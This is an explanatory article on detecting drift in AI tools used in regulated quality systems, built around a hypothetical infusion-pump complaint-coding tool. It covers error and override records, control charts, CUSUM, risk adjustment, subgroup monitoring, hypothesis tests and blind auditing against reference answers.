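# Trending AI errors, missed signals and user overrides in quality systems to detect drift

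## What a quality system records about an AI tool, and what drift is

A quality system is the set of procedures and records that a regulated organisation uses to control its work and to find and correct faults in it. Drug makers, medical device makers and hospitals all have one, partly because regulators require it. The procedures set out how staff should do a job, such as releasing a batch of tablets or answering a customer whose pump has broken, and the records show what happened when they did it. The drug industry's common description is *Pharmaceutical Quality System Q10* (2008), a guideline from ICH, the international body through which regulators and manufacturers agree on technical standards. It describes a system "to direct and control a pharmaceutical company with regard to quality", with four parts: monitoring of processes and products, correction of faults, control of changes,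 and regular management review.

AI tools now do some of the work that quality systems govern, such as sorting complaints, drafting reports, reading scans and warning of a patient's decline. When a tool errs or a user disagrees with it, the quality records may include the event. Staff can count these events each month, which quality departments call trending, and look for signs that the tool is getting worse or that people are using it in ways nobody tested. What staff can learn from the counts depends on what each record contains and on who had to notice the event for it to be recorded.

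### The kinds of record

An AI tool's output is incorrect when it conflicts with a reference answer, which is whatever the checker takes as correct, such as an independent expert's reading of the same case. An error goes unrecorded until someone makes this comparison.

A missed signal is a case the tool should have flagged but did not. It is also an incorrect output, but it deserves its own name because it stays among the unflagged cases, where it is much harder to find than a false alarm that is sent to someone for review.

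An override is a user's recorded decision to reject, change or ignore the tool's output. It is evidence that the user disagreed with the output, but the user may be wrong.

A complaint is a report from a user, customer or patient that a product or tool did not work as it should. A deviation is a recorded departure from an approved procedure or specification. If the procedure requires a reviewer to read each case and the reviewer signs off forty unread, that is a deviation even if all forty were right. For trending, an audit finding is a failure to meet a requirement, recorded by an internal auditor, a customer or an inspector. The 2015 edition of the ISO 9000 standard, as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit findings*, defines the term more broadly, so a finding can also indicate that everything conformed.

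Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) is the formal process of finding a fault's cause, removing it and checking that the remedy worked. ICH defines corrective action as removing the cause of a fault that has already appeared, and preventive action as removing the cause of one that has not appeared yet. Complaints, deviations, audits and trends can all lead to a CAPA, though most single records should not. Training slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advise keeping simple, contained problems in the complaint file and sending complex or systemic ones to CAPA. Sending too many problems to CAPA overwhelms the process, but systemic causes go uncorrected if too few are sent.

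### A complaint desk with an AI tool

A hypothetical company makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. Customers send it 10,500 complaints a month. An AI tool reads each complaint and assigns a category code, such as "battery" or "alarm", which a human reviewer accepts or changes. The tool also flags 500 complaints that the company may have to report to a regulator, because the text suggests that someone was harmed or could have been. A safety specialist reads those 500 and decides whether each must be reported. Only the reviewer reads the other 10,000, and the reviewer's instructions cover the code but not the flag.

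The word "complaint" has two meanings in this company. The 10,500 complaints are about pumps, and they are the AI tool's input. A complaint about the tool itself would come from someone like a reviewer who tells the software team that the codes have looked odd since Tuesday. A rise in pump complaints may mean only that the tool has more complaints to process that month.

A single coding error by an AI tool can appear in several quality records or in none. For example, a nurse may write that a pump went dark and came back when she plugged it in. The right code is "battery", but the tool gives "display". If the reviewer notices and changes it, the company has an override, with both codes and perhaps a reason. If the reviewer is on the two-hundredth complaint of the day and accepts "display", the file looks the same as one that the tool and the reviewer both got right. The company then records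 an incorrect output only if someone later samples this complaint and codes it afresh. An auditor might also happen to find the error and write an audit finding. If the company learns that the reviewer never opened the text, it has a deviation as well.

A missed flag is worse. Suppose a hospital reports that a pump's alarm did not sound when a line blocked, and that the patient "needed some extra attention afterwards". The tool correctly assigns the code "alarm" but fails to raise a flag. The reviewer accepts the code. The quality system records no deviation or override, because the reviewer followed the procedure and agreed with the tool, and the safety specialist never sees the case.

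If the quality system records a missed case at all, the record may come months later and from outside the company. The hospital may call to ask what the company concluded, which creates a second complaint, or an inspector may read through the alarm cases and find one that should have been reported to the regulator. The company could also look for missed cases by having specialists read a share of the 10,000 unflagged complaints. An alert reviewer might also send the case to the safety specialist unasked. This overrides the tool, which didn't flag the case, but if the screen has no button for an override, the reviewer will email the correction and the quality system will never record it.

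A person looks at every code and so has a chance to catch each wrong one. But people find a missed signal only if they check cases the tool didn't flag, so a month with no recorded missed signals is weak evidence that there were none.

### How a tool drifts

Drift is a change over time in an AI tool's performance, or in the data or conditions on which its performance depends. The definition includes both because people use the word for both. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, uses "model drift" for the deterioration itself. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on how to measure AI-enabled devices in real use, uses the same term for the changes in patients, inputs, clinical practice and infrastructure that may lead to deterioration. The changes and the deterioration do not always occur together. For example, complaints may grow longer, or start to arrive from a new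 country, while the tool codes them as well as before.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes in the data by which part of the pairing between *X* and *Y* has changed, where *X* is the tool's input and *Y* is the right answer.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *P(X)* changes while *P(Y|X)*, the probability of each right answer given the input, stays the same. Suppose the pump company launches a pump for home use. Patients now write many of the complaints, and where a nurse would have written "occlusion alarm", they write "it keeps beeping at me". The right code for any given sentence has not changed, but the tool now receives many sentences of a kind that was rare in its training data. In a hospital, the cause may be a new laboratory test whose results are not comparable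 with those of the old one.

In label shift, a closely related change, the mix of right answers *P(Y)* changes while the cases within each category look the same as before. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a disease model trained when the disease was rare and then used during an outbreak. Suppose the pump company's tool miscodes 20 in every 100 battery complaints and 2 in every 100 of the rest. In a month with 1,000 battery complaints it makes 390 errors, a little under 4 per cent of the 10,500 total. If a bad batch of batteries then raises the 1,000 to 2,500 while the total stays the same, the tool makes 660 errors, over 6 per cent, even though its error rate within each category hasn't changed.

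The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change, which is called concept drift. *P(Y|X)* changes, and in the pure case *P(X)* does not. In March the pump company decides to code a leaking connector as "tubing" instead of "housing". The same sentence now has a different correct code, but the tool keeps giving the old one. This also happens in medicine when new guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same findings. A company that monitors only the inputs will miss the change because the inputs look the same as before.

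Real changes seldom involve only one kind of drift. The home pump brings new writers and quite possibly new faults. Dolin and colleagues warn that a test for covariate shift assumes a stable relation between inputs and answers, and that this usually can't be verified without separate testing.

Another form of drift begins with the software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists several causes: updates to the model, its instructions or its tools, and changes to the record templates it reads. An update that improves a tool on average can still make it worse on some cases. Guan and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained further on new data loses ability on cases it used to handle, including rare conditions. At the pump company, an update might improve the coding of English complaints but worsen the coding of Spanish ones. A change in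 how the tool is graded can also look like a change in the tool, for example when a second AI model that grades it is updated or a new human expert grades more strictly.

Lastly, the users can change. FDA counts user behaviour and the tool's place in the workflow among the factors that affect how a system behaves in practice. Suppose two reviewers with ten years' experience of pump complaints retire and temporary staff replace them. The tool's outputs are the same as last month's, but errors that the previous reviewers would have caught now enter the files. Overrides fall, so the tool seems to have improved.

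### Why a fixed model can still get worse

An AI model's accuracy can fall even when nobody has changed the model. A model with fixed internals and settings, and no randomness in how it picks an answer, will give the same sentence the same code next year as today. But its accuracy is the share of incoming cases it answers correctly, which also depends on what customers report and which answers the company counts as right. Customers may start reporting different problems, and the right answers may change as the company revises its procedures or learns more about its pumps.

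Guan and colleagues use the phrase "AI aging" for this decline within an unchanged setting. The decline can be abrupt, as when a new web form cuts off every complaint after 200 characters. It can also be so gradual that no single month looks unusual, so quality departments use control charts, which plot a rate over time with limits for chance variation. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, call decline a potential risk rather than an inevitable event, and they treat retraining as an option to consider after an investigation has found the cause.

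### Degradation and misuse

Performance degradation means the tool gives worse answers within its intended use, meaning the task, users and conditions for which it was tested and approved. Misuse means people apply the tool outside that intended use, or skip the checks that the procedure assumes. Helsedirektoratet wants error reports to cover both, which makes sense because both can produce the same symptom.

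Suppose the share of wrong codes in the pump company's files doubles. The tool may have become worse at coding customer complaints. The service department may have started feeding it engineers' repair notes, which nobody tested it on. Or the reviewers may have started accepting a whole screen of codes at once. This is called over-reliance, which means accepting an AI tool's output without the checking that the procedure assumes. If the tool has become worse, the company might replace the model or return to the old version. If the problem is over-reliance, a new model would do little, and the reviewers would need training, more time or a different screen.

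The two can overlap. If the home pump's complaints flow into the tool automatically because nobody thought to stop them, the inputs have drifted and the tool is also working outside its intended use, even though no individual did anything wrong. Investigators need records that let them see that the new errors come from home pumps.

### What each record needs

That is only possible if the information was recorded from the start. A bare note that "the AI got one wrong" is enough to correct a single file but not to identify a trend. The table shows the minimum to record, filled in for the nurse's complaint in the version where the reviewer catches the error.

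| Field | Example entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and model version | Coder 3.2, model of 14 May | Comparing errors before and after an update |
| Date | 3 June | Placing the error in the month when the tool made it |
| Site | Leeds complaint desk | Seeing whether one location stands out |
| User role | Agency reviewer | Separating a change in staff from a change in the tool |
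| Input type | Web form, hospital pump, English | Finding new or untested kinds of input |
| Tool's output | "Display", no flag | Knowing what the tool produced before anyone changed it |
| Final decision | "Battery", no flag | Telling an override from an acceptance |
| Reason | Pump restarted on mains power | Sorting tool errors from matters of preference |
| Severity | Minor, no harm | Keeping one missed injury from vanishing among hundreds of small miscodes |

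The record should include both the date the tool made an error and the date the error was found. If the tool makes an error in June and an auditor finds it in September, the error counts toward June's rate. The tool's output is also easy to lose, because many systems overwrite it with the reviewer's code.

The company also needs most of these fields for uneventful cases. Forty overrides at Leeds are 10% of 400 complaints but only 1% of 4,000, and the company can get that total, the denominator, only from a log of everything the tool did. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose such a log, called MedLog. Each time a model runs, the software opens a record with nine core fields: a header with the time and an identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, the model's internal workings, the outputs, the outcomes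 and any feedback. The identifier lets staff or software attach an outcome weeks later, and a record exists even when the model fails to produce an answer. MedLog has no core field for severity, so a company that adopted it would have to add one.

Ordinary complaint files record much less than this. The current US rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Control of records*, requires a device maker to record information such as the device's name, the date the complaint came in, the complainant's details and any corrective action. It does not list the version of an AI tool that sorted the complaint or the code the tool first assigned.

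## Turning records into a trend: rates, control charts and time to detection

With these records, the pump company can count the errors, overrides or complaints each month, but a raw count also rises when the tool has more work. If a recall raises monthly complaints from 10,500 to 14,000 and the tool still miscodes 2% of them, the number of wrong codes rises from 210 to 280 even though the tool is no worse than before.

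### Choosing a denominator

Dividing the count by the number of cases in which someone could have recorded the event removes this effect. For wrong codes found in an audit, that is the number of codes audited, because nobody looked for errors in the rest. For overrides, it is the number of codes that reviewers saw, and for missed signals, the number of unflagged complaints that a specialist reread. A denominator for complaints about the tool is harder to choose, because anyone who uses it might complain at any time, but the number of active users is reasonable.

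Software logs don't always supply the right denominator for a rate. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built itself. The number of times an algorithm runs overstates its use, because the software processes every scan that fits a rule, whether or not a radiologist wants the result. The number of clicks on "accept", "rework" or "reject" may understate it, because radiologists can read a result without clicking. A company that switches from rejections per run to rejections per click will therefore create a jump in its trend.

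The denominator, the number of runs, should also have its own chart. At Mayo, the weekly runs of two algorithms fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software stopped sending those scans to the algorithm. A chart of errors alone would have shown no problem, because an algorithm that never runs makes no errors.

A rate with a small denominator varies more by chance. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) plots the monthly average of a blood-sugar measure at a clinic for children with diabetes. Few children came in April 2020, the first month of Denmark's Covid lockdown. On a chart that ignores the number of patients, that month's average lies above the upper limit and seems to need an explanation. When the limits are adjusted for the number of patients, it lies inside them.

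### A control chart for a proportion

Every process varies a little from month to month for no particular reason, which statisticians call common-cause variation. Special-cause variation has a specific source, such as a software update. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that both can lower an AI tool's measured performance. A hospital therefore needs a statistical procedure to tell them apart, and the standard one is a control chart.

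For a proportion, such as the share of audited codes that are wrong, the chart has a centre line at the usual rate *p* and limits at

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of cases checked that month. The square root is the standard deviation of the rate, meaning the typical size of its chance variation. A point outside the limits is a signal to investigate.

Suppose an expert independently codes 400 random complaints each month, and the tool's code is usually wrong in 2% of them. The company expects 8 errors a month. The standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so the upper limit is 4.1%, or 16.4 errors, and the chart signals at 17. The lower limit falls below zero, so the chart cannot signal an improvement.

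If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the company should expect 16 errors a month, one short of the 17 that trigger a signal. Under the binomial distribution, which assumes that every code has the same independent chance of being wrong, the chance of 17 or more errors is about 43%. The signal therefore takes 1/0.43, or 2.3, months on average, and the chance that three months pass without one is almost one in five. Meanwhile the tool produces 210 extra wrong codes a month, or almost 500 in the average time to detection.

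A smaller audit detects a change much more slowly. If the company audits 100 codes a month, it expects 2 errors and the chart signals at 7. If the error rate doubles, the chance of a signal is under 11% a month and detection takes about nine months. By then the tool has produced about 2,000 extra wrong codes.

The chart also gives false alarms. If the rate stays at 2%, the chance of 17 or more errors in 400 is 0.34% a month, or about one false alarm every 25 years. The textbook figure for a point above the upper limit is lower, at 0.135%, because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, while counts of rare errors have a longer tail on the high side. For small audits it is safer to calculate the chance directly. A common rule, which Dolin and colleagues repeat, is to trust the bell curve only if the expected number of errors is at least 5, a condition the 400-code audit meets but the 100-code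 audit does not.

All of this depends on knowing the usual rate. One month with 8 errors in 400 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 4%, so a single month cannot serve as a baseline. Anhøj and colleagues warn that limits become less reliable when they rest on fewer than about 20 to 25 points, or about two years of monthly audits. The company could take its baseline from a large test before release, or audit 100 codes a week and have 20 points in five months. It should then freeze the baseline, because if it recalculates the average every month, the centre line will move with a slow decline.

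Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Suppose reviewers override 5% of all 10,500 codes. The formula puts the limits at about 4.4% and 5.6%, and a holiday month with different reviewers could easily fall outside them. The formula accounts only for chance variation, but real rates also move a little with staffing and season. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets out a correction. Analysts first express each month's distance from the average in standard deviations. They then take the average size of the change between successive months, divide it by 1.128, and multiply the width of the limits by the result. The limits widen if months differ by more than chance would explain.

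### Adding up small departures: the CUSUM

The ordinary control chart judges each month on its own. Five months in a row with 14 errors would be strong evidence of a change from 8, yet none of them reaches 17. A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries the evidence forward:

*C* = max(0, previous *C* + errors − *k*)

The sum *C* starts at zero. Each month the company adds the number of errors and subtracts an allowance *k*, set between the number it normally expects and the number it would expect after the change it wants to detect. In good months the sum falls but never goes below zero, so a long run of good months cannot hide a later rise in errors. The CUSUM signals when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*.

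*The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* gives the standard choice of *k* for counts as the difference between the two expected numbers of errors, divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. For 8 and 16 errors, this is 8/0.693, or about 11.5. The formula in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) treats each code as right or wrong and gives 0.0289 per code, or about 11.6 for 400 codes. The two values are nearly the same because errors are rare.

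The next table follows five invented months with *k* at 11.6 and *h* at 6.

| Month | Errors in 400 codes | Errors − *k* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 15 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 4.4 | 9.6 |

The CUSUM signals in the fifth month, and the control chart never does.

The threshold determines how often the CUSUM gives a false alarm. Analysts can find that rate by simulating thousands of series in which nothing has changed, or by using a Markov chain, which tracks the probability of each value of *C* from one month to the next. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) reports similar results from the two methods on one example, though simulation took about 300 times as long. With *AIM-CU*, a software tool for monitoring clinical AI, the user enters an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the tool computes the settings and the likely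 delay in detecting a change.

For the pump company, a Markov-chain calculation with *h* = 6 gives the middle column below. The detection times assume that *C* is at zero when the error rate rises.

| Average number of months | Control chart, 400 codes | CUSUM, 400 codes | Control chart, 100 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until a false alarm, rate still 2% | 297 | about 440 | 246 |
| Until a signal, rate rises to 3% | 10 | 7 | 32 |
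| Until a signal, rate rises to 4% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 9.4 |

The CUSUM detects the small rise faster and gives fewer false alarms. The two methods differ little when the rate doubles, and either would almost certainly signal in the first month if the rate jumped to 8%.

With fewer cases the gap can be far wider. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) simulated a urology practice with 26 relevant patients a quarter, where the share of unnecessary bone scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. Every chart had the same false-alarm rate, 10% over five years. The control chart for a proportion took 23 quarters on average to signal, almost six years. Two kinds of CUSUM took 6.7 and 7.2 quarters. An exponentially weighted moving average, which averages all past results but gives recent ones more weight, took 5.5 quarters.

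The same researchers judged the control chart the easiest to read because it shows the actual rate. A manager who has not learned the CUSUM method cannot interpret a value of 9.6. A company can use both, the CUSUM to detect small lasting changes and the control chart to detect sudden ones and show what happened. After a CUSUM signal, someone has to reset the sum to zero before the method can detect a new change.

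No alarm threshold gives both quick detection and few false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) reports an experiment on clinical risk models for 16 diseases that inserted an artificial shift into each of 48 runs. At the lowest of three thresholds, the CUSUM caught the shift in 41 runs but gave 59 false alarms. At the highest, it caught 38 and gave 11 false alarms, but the average delay for the shifts it caught rose from about 1.5 time windows to 2.9.

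Frequent data make it easier to detect drift quickly with few false alarms. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tested daily monitoring of an AI model that reads mammograms. When they shifted its results by one and a half standard deviations, the CUSUM signalled within five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. They tracked the share of scans the model called negative, which requires no reference answers. The company could likewise track the share of complaints that its tool codes as "battery". But such a chart detects only a change in the tool's outputs, so somebody must then find out whether the new outputs are wrong.

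### Adjusting for a changing case mix

The earlier example of a bad batch of batteries, which raised the error rate of an unchanged tool, would also make a control chart misleading. At that example's error rates of 20% for battery complaints and 2% for the rest, an audit of 400 codes in an ordinary month would include about 38 battery complaints, and the company would expect 15 errors. The chart would signal at 27. After the bad batch, the audit would include about 95 battery complaints, and the expected number of errors would rise to 25. A month with 27 errors, only two more than expected, would then trigger a signal even though the tool was doing about as well on each kind of complaint as before.

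Risk adjustment replaces the fixed expectation with one calculated from the cases that arrived. The analyst uses baseline data to estimate the chance *p* of an error for each case, given its type, and compares the number of errors with the sum of those chances. Hospitals do this when they compare surgeons, because some operate on sicker patients.

A risk-adjusted CUSUM applies the idea case by case. To test whether the odds of an error have doubled, the company adds a score to a running sum for each audited code. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the result if the odds have doubled divided by its probability if they haven't. If *p* is the case's usual probability of error, a wrong code adds ln(2/(1 + *p*)) and a right one subtracts ln(1 + *p*). A wrong code adds 0.51 for a battery complaint, where *p* is 0.2, and 0.67 for any other complaint, where *p* is 0.02, because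 errors are less expected on easier cases.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used this method on two commercial AI tools for chest X-rays, run on stored images from a British hospital trust. They had no reference answers, so they tracked how often each tool reported each finding against the rate predicted from patients' age and sex. To set each limit, they simulated 5,000 series with no change and aimed for a false-alarm probability of about 5%. Most findings were stable. One tool began to report one finding more often than predicted and two others less often, and the second tool reported one finding more often than predicted. They note that age and sex may not capture every difference between patients, so a signal could still reflect a change in the patients.

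The same caution applies to audits. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes a risk-adjusted CUSUM for setups where a second AI model grades the first and clinicians check a random sample of its grades. Rising disagreement between the clinicians and the grading model may mean that the grading model has drifted, or that the clinical system or the patients have changed. A signal should therefore lead to a review of all three.

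Risk adjustment can also hide a problem that matters. After the bad batch of batteries, the company's files contain more wrong codes, but the adjusted chart counts the increase as expected. The company needs the adjusted chart to show whether the tool has changed and the unadjusted rate to show how many errors reach the reviewers. It must also choose its adjustments with care, since a model that adjusts for software version would hide a decline caused by an update.

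### Splitting the series, and the false alarms that follow

An overall error rate can hide a serious rise in errors in one group. Suppose a tenth of complaints are in Spanish, and an update raises the tool's error rate on them from 2% to 12%. The overall rate rises only to 3%, which the control chart takes about ten months to detect. A separate chart for the 40 or so Spanish complaints in each audit would signal at 4 errors and detect the change in about six weeks. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) likewise uses a separate CUSUM for groups of patients that are scarce in the data or on which the model does poorly.

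The fields in each record, such as site, language and user role, are natural ways to split the data. After an update, software version is the most useful field, because a decline that begins on the day of the change was probably caused by it.

However, every extra chart adds false alarms. One chart may have only a 0.34% chance of a false alarm each month, but twenty such charts, if they vary independently, have a 55% chance of at least one in a year. The chance is higher for small groups, and the chart of Spanish complaints has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm each month. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of findings, tools and directions they tested, and they acknowledge that some of their signals may be due to chance.

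Knowing how many signals chance alone would produce helps in interpreting a control chart. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes control charts on the changes that staff made to AI-drawn outlines for radiotherapy. The charts marked 3.0% of outlines as outliers, which is less than the roughly 4.6% that the same rules would mark in purely random, bell-shaped data.

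The simplest remedy is to widen the limits as the number of charts grows. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive-care units, draws one pair of limits that should contain 95% of units by chance and another that should contain 99.8%, and it widens the outer pair further when units vary more than chance predicts. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. These suit a company that has hundreds of series and can tolerate a few wasted investigations. Both approaches slow detection, so the company should choose in advance the few splits it has reason to worry about, and treat a signal in any other as a prompt to check next month's data.

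### The case for formal hypothesis tests

Most organisations do much less than this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. They argue that the checks clinicians make are often manual and sporadic, and rely on averages, so harm may occur before anyone notices a decline. They propose treating monitoring as a series of statistical hypothesis tests with known error rates.

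They separate two questions that drift monitoring tends to merge. The first test asks whether the data have changed since before release. If they have, a second asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. With *M*₀ for performance before release, *M*₁ for performance now and *τ* for the largest acceptable drop, the second test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*

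H₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*

The company rejects H₀ and concludes that the tool has become unacceptably worse only if the observed drop is too large to attribute to chance. The test limits the probability of a false alarm, and its power is the probability that it detects a real decline of a given size. A variant tests whether current performance is below a fixed minimum, without comparing it with past performance. If the test finds a decline, analysts look for the patient groups in which it is greatest.

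The strongest part of this proposal is *τ*. A control chart signals any change that chance can't explain, and when it covers all 10,500 codes a month, that includes changes too small to matter. To set *τ*, someone must decide before the data arrive how much worse the tool may become. Guan and colleagues build the same kind of threshold into their definition of degradation.

Dolin and colleagues also compare their approach with three alternatives. Continual learning, in which the model updates itself as data arrive, needs a steady supply of correct answers and leaves no fixed version to audit. Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that a change has occurred, but depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods check whether new cases still look interchangeable with old ones, but patients from the same site or period resemble one another,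 which violates the assumption of interchangeability.

The paper classes control charts as heuristics, useful in practice but without the guarantees of a formal test. This overstates the difference, because the CUSUM with the standard *k* is a rescaled form of the sequential probability ratio test, a formal test that Abraham Wald designed for data that arrive over time, and the CUSUM's false-alarm rate can be calculated. A comparison of "before" and "after" is valid only if the company makes it once. If the company repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is up to 46%, assuming independent monthly samples. Dolin and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend methods that allow for repeated looks. For a monthly audit, such a method would be very similar to a CUSUM, with *k* and *h* chosen to suit the drop the company will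 tolerate.

### Few labels, late labels and small sites

The main practical objection is that reference answers, which machine-learning researchers call labels, are expensive, and testing whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount requires many of them. Suppose the pump company will tolerate a rise in errors from 2% to 3%, and the true rate is 4%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on 400 codes would need at least 19 errors to show that the rate is above 3%, and the chance of finding that many is only about 25%. To raise the chance to 80%, the company needs about 2,000 codes, which is five months of audits at 400 a month or twenty months at 100.

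Dolin and colleagues treat scarce labels as an open problem and suggest two ways to manage with few of them. One is to use a surrogate, a measure that is easier to get and tends to agree with the right answer. For example, a hospital might use readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. A surrogate can also drift, so it needs its own checks. The other is to label the most informative cases, such as those the model is least certain about. This finds errors efficiently, but the error rate in such a sample is a poor estimate of the tool's overall rate, so the company should keep these cases out of its monthly trend.

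Labels can also arrive late. An engineer may learn what was wrong with a pump only after the customer returns it and the laboratory takes it apart. If that takes two months, the average detection time for a doubled error rate rises from 2.3 months to 4.3. The most recent months will also look better than they are, because many of their errors have not been found yet. The company can wait to plot each month until its labels are complete, and in the meantime watch measures that need no labels, such as the mix of codes.

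Drift is hardest to detect at small sites because they have few cases. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) show in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* that the behaviour of a CUSUM depends on a hospital's volume and its usual failure rate. A threshold that suits a large hospital may give a small one a quite different false-alarm rate, so they set the threshold separately for each hospital and each measure. This makes false-alarm rates comparable, but small sites still have few cases to learn from. A complaint desk that can audit only 25 codes a month will be slow to notice a doubling of its error rate, whatever chart it uses. Pooling its audits with those of other desks that run the same version of the tool works well for detecting software faults, but badly for faults specific to that desk.

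Dolin and colleagues also assume that cases within each period are independent, but complaints often aren't. If one hospital sends 30 near-identical letters about the same fault and the tool miscodes them all, an auditor may count one mistake several times. Sampling one letter from each such batch prevents this. The Dolin framework covers only predictive models, not those that generate text. An auditor can mark a category code right or wrong, so the calculations here apply to a tool that picks codes, whatever kind of model it uses. For a tool that drafts letters to customers, the auditor first needs a definition of an error.

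## Incorrect outputs: checking a random sample against a reference answer

A control chart of errors needs a steady supply of checked outputs, which a company can get from a standing audit. Each month it draws a random sample of the tool's outputs, obtains a reference answer for each and counts the differences. The audit matters most when nobody else reads the output. As *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out, hospitals lose their usual audits of discrepancies between readers when an AI tool reports normal X-rays on its own, so radiologists could read a random selection of those X-rays instead.

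### Defining an error

The pump company should write down what counts as an error before anyone checks a case. This is fairly easy for a category code, which is wrong if it differs from the reference code. The company then only has to decide how to treat awkward cases, such as a complaint that describes two faults. Free text is harder to judge because a letter or a clinical note has no single correct wording.

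Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much the error rate depends on what counts as an error. They tested three commercial AI scribes, which turn a conversation between clinician and patient into a clinical note, on the same 142 consultations. AI models searched the 565 notes for possible errors, and a second round of AI review tried to refute each one. A reviewing model told strictly to reject anything it could defensibly reject confirmed 9.3% of a sample of 1,295 suspected errors. The same model with lenient instructions confirmed 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A company that rewrites its checking instructions will therefore create a jump in its error trend, and should recheck some old cases under the new instructions to measure the jump.

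The definition must also specify the unit, such as a sentence or a whole note. One evaluation that Fox and colleagues cite found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If such errors occur independently, a note of 20 sentences has a 26% chance of containing at least one. A chart of the tool's error rate has to use the same unit throughout.

Errors also need severity grades. Fox and colleagues used three. Critical errors could plausibly change treatment or safety, supporting errors make the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral errors have no plausible consequence. At the pump company, failing to flag an injury would be critical, coding a battery fault as "display" would usually be supporting, and confusing two codes for cosmetic scratches would be peripheral. Critical errors need their own chart because, in a combined count, a fall in trivial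 errors can hide a rise in dangerous ones. Grading adds some noise. When a physician graded 20 omissions using the written definitions, 14 grades matched the reference and the other six were one grade away.

### Drawing and weighting the sample

A computer should pick the cases at random from the log of everything the tool handled, including cases it failed to process. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that received 601,609 mammograms in Moscow in 2021 and 2022 and did not process 8,348 of them, or 1.4%. The team tracked technical failures separately every month. If these exceeded 10%, the team asked the developer to investigate.

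A random sample contains few cases from small groups, such as the 40 or so Spanish complaints in the pump company's audit of 400. The company can audit 160 more of these, but it can't simply pool the results, because Spanish complaints would then make up over a third of the audit. It should instead apply each group's error rate to the number of complaints in that group. The table shows this calculation for a month in which the tool codes Spanish complaints badly.

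| Group | Complaints that month | Audited | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,050 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 126 |
| All others | 9,450 | 360 | 7 | 1.9% | 184 |
| Total | 10,500 | 560 | 31 | – | 310 |

The pooled error rate is 5.5% (31 of 560), but the weighted estimate is 3.0% (310 of 10,500). Each audited Spanish complaint represents about 5 complaints and each of the other audited complaints about 26, so an error in one of the others adds more to the weighted estimate.

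### Hiding the tool's answer

The checker should receive the complaint without the tool's code, its flag or the reviewer's final decision. After the checker assigns a code, software compares it with the tool's. If the two differ, a second specialist chooses between them without knowing which came from the tool. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* advises also checking a random sample of agreements, because both may have made the same mistake.

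A checker who sees the tool's answer first can hide a decline in the tool's accuracy. Suppose the company measured a 2% error rate in a blind test before release, so it expects 8 errors in a monthly sample of 400 codes. The rate then doubles, and the sample contains 16 wrong codes. A careful checker working blind finds all 16, but one who sees the tool's codes may accept half of the wrong ones as reasonable and report the 8 errors the company expects.

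An effect of that size is realistic. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a mammography experiment in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) calls the tendency to favour an AI system's decision "automation bias" and warns that fatigue may strengthen it.

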